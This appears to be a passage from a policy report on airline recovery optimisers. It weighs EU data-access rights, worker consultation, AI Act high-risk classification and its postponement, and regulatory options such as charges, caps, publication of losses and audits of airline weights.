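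In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to someone's data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested the company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. For example, an airline could use a sensitivity report to tell a passenger whether frequent-flyer status would have secured the last seat.

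Crews can also seek disclosure through their representatives. Directive 2002/14/EC requires larger employers in the EU to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to cause substantial changes in how work is organised. Introducing an optimiser that rearranges rosters could qualify. The representatives could ask how it counts late finishes and nights away, but employers can withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business, and consultation doesn't give workers a veto. In the US, the Railway Labor Act requires airlines to bargain with unions over pay, rules and working conditions, so a union could seek a contract clause giving it access to the optimiser's weights.

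### Whether the AI Act covers a recovery optimiser

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes its most demanding duties on high-risk systems. Those duties would apply to a recovery optimiser only if it met the Act's definition of an AI system and its purpose was on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The EU's definition of an AI system is unclear for this kind of software. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. But they exclude systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, as well as classical heuristics that use fixed rules or trial and error instead of learning from data. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties points out in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the guidelines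 exclude systems for improving mathematical optimisation but treat optimising a cost function as a possible AI objective.

KLM's simulated annealing looks like a classical heuristic, while OPSD combines heuristics with mathematical optimisation. Even the reinforcement learning system by Ding and colleagues might fall outside the definition, because it learns which kind of change to try next, and the guidelines exclude, for example, learned search strategies that speed up optimisation.

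Passenger rebooking would probably not be high-risk even if the software counted as AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list of stand-alone high-risk uses is exhaustive. The list includes certain systems for road traffic, credit scoring and emergency calls, but has no category for deciding which airline passengers travel first.

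Crew assignment comes closer to falling under the employment category, which covers software that allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. The draft guidelines exclude systems that rely only on neutral facts tied to the job, such as availability, location or a required qualification.

| What the software uses to assign crews | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Location, licence and remaining legal hours | Outside the task-allocation category |
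| Punctuality, or how often someone accepts extra shifts | Inside |
| Health data used only for safety | Outside the performance-monitoring category |
| Health data used to judge performance | Probably inside |

One of the draft's examples of task allocation is a retail scheduler that gives fewer or less important shifts to workers who decline offers. None of the examples involve airline crews, but an airline that favoured crew members with a record of accepting late changes would be doing something similar. The published descriptions of KLM's and OPSD's crew rules don't mention scoring crew members this way.

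The same category covers decisions that affect the terms of people's work. Crews might argue that this includes repeated changes to their hours or days off, whatever data the software uses. A system would not fall outside the category just because a controller approves each plan, since the draft classifies software by its intended purpose.

If the system were classed as high-risk, the Act would require technical documentation explaining what it optimises for and how its parameters matter, which is close to a register of weights. Authorities could inspect that documentation, and employers would have to tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it.

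None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for employment systems and the other systems on this list. The Commission was due to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

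### Setting a price, setting a limit or publishing outcomes

A regulator that wanted to change how airlines share out losses could charge for a harm, cap it or make airlines publish who suffers it. The four plans described earlier show how much the choice matters. The airline initially prices an hour of passengers' time at €5 and puts no price on crew members' nights away.

| Intervention | Plan chosen | Passengers' lost time | Crew members away overnight |
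|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 900 hours | 6 |
| Charge another €15 per passenger-hour | C | 300 hours | 18 |
| Cap passengers' lost time at 750 hours | B | 700 hours | 0 |
| Publish both groups' losses | A, at least at first | 900 hours | 6 |

The charge saves passengers the most time, but it triples the number of crew members away overnight because their nights away still have no price. Because it rises with every minute, the charge also avoids the sudden jump in EU261 compensation. However, the regulator has to set the amount, and an airline can still impose a severe loss on a few people if it is willing to pay the charge.

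A cap doesn't require the regulator to put a value on time, and in this case it also helps crews. Like a crew's duty limit, it protects people more firmly than a price but doesn't lead the software to do better than the minimum. On a bad day there may be no plan that meets the cap, and airlines may then cancel flights to comply, as some did under the Tarmac Delay Rule. Caps therefore make most sense for serious harms that an airline can nearly always prevent.

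Publishing outcomes requires the least knowledge from the regulator and leaves the airline free to choose its plan, but it works only if passengers, unions, managers or regulators react to the figures. The figures could cover connecting passengers, disabled passengers, people flying to small airports, frequent flyers and crews. For each group, the airline could report the average loss and the loss for the worst-off tenth, so that readers can see when a few people have very long delays despite a good average.

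Publication is a sensible first step because a regulator needs to know who bears the losses before it can choose a good price or cap. It would also show whether a later rule simply moved the harm from passengers to crews. Comparisons between airlines would have to allow for weather, congestion and network type.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Airlines have a legitimate reason to keep their exact weights secret, as KLM did when it had its prices altered before publication. A competitor that knew the price of a missed connection on each route could work out which customers KLM most wanted to keep. Publishing every airline's weights might also help airlines copy one another and compete less on how they treat passengers.

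Yet the KLM study shows how much an airline can reveal without disclosing its real prices. It includes the full formula, the hard constraints, the number of missed connections and the percentage changes in cost. A regulator could inspect the exact weights in confidence and publish only its findings. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling takes a similar approach to personal data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much of it the person concerned may see. But outsiders have to trust the inspector's judgement.

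Airlines may also game any published measure. Publishing missed connections alongside punctuality would expose the trade-off seen in KLM's punctuality experiment, though an airline could then neglect something else. Auditors can make gaming harder by publishing the whole range of delays instead of a single cut-off and by testing the software on disruptions the airline hasn't seen, but they can't prevent an airline from neglecting a harm that nobody measures.

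### Decision time and commercial freedom

Most of these measures don't require an audit in the middle of a disruption, which airlines can reasonably say controllers have no time for. The airline can prepare the register, sensitivity report and reviews beforehand, and the software can save the log automatically. Controllers only need to spend time looking at alternative plans and giving reasons for overrides.

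Computing the alternatives may be quick enough. In KLM's flight-delay tests, one run of the simplest search took four to seven seconds on average, depending on the time of day. Five consecutive runs with different caps would therefore take about 35 seconds at most, although a single short run may find a worse plan than KLM's full method. Reading the results is a bigger problem, so the display could show two or three plans with the software's preferred one already selected. A controller in a hurry could then accept it and explain any override later.

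The broadest objection is that how to weight costs is a commercial choice. An airline pays for the aircraft and crews, and a low-cost carrier may reasonably offer less protection than an expensive one. If a regulator imposed the same weights on both, fares could rise for people who would rather risk a delay.

But passengers can't make that choice if they don't know how an airline will treat them, and they have few alternatives once they are stranded. The commercial argument is a good reason to let airlines set different weights, but not to let them keep their priorities secret. US airlines must already explain who boards first when a flight is oversold, and they could also explain who gets the first empty seat after a cancellation.
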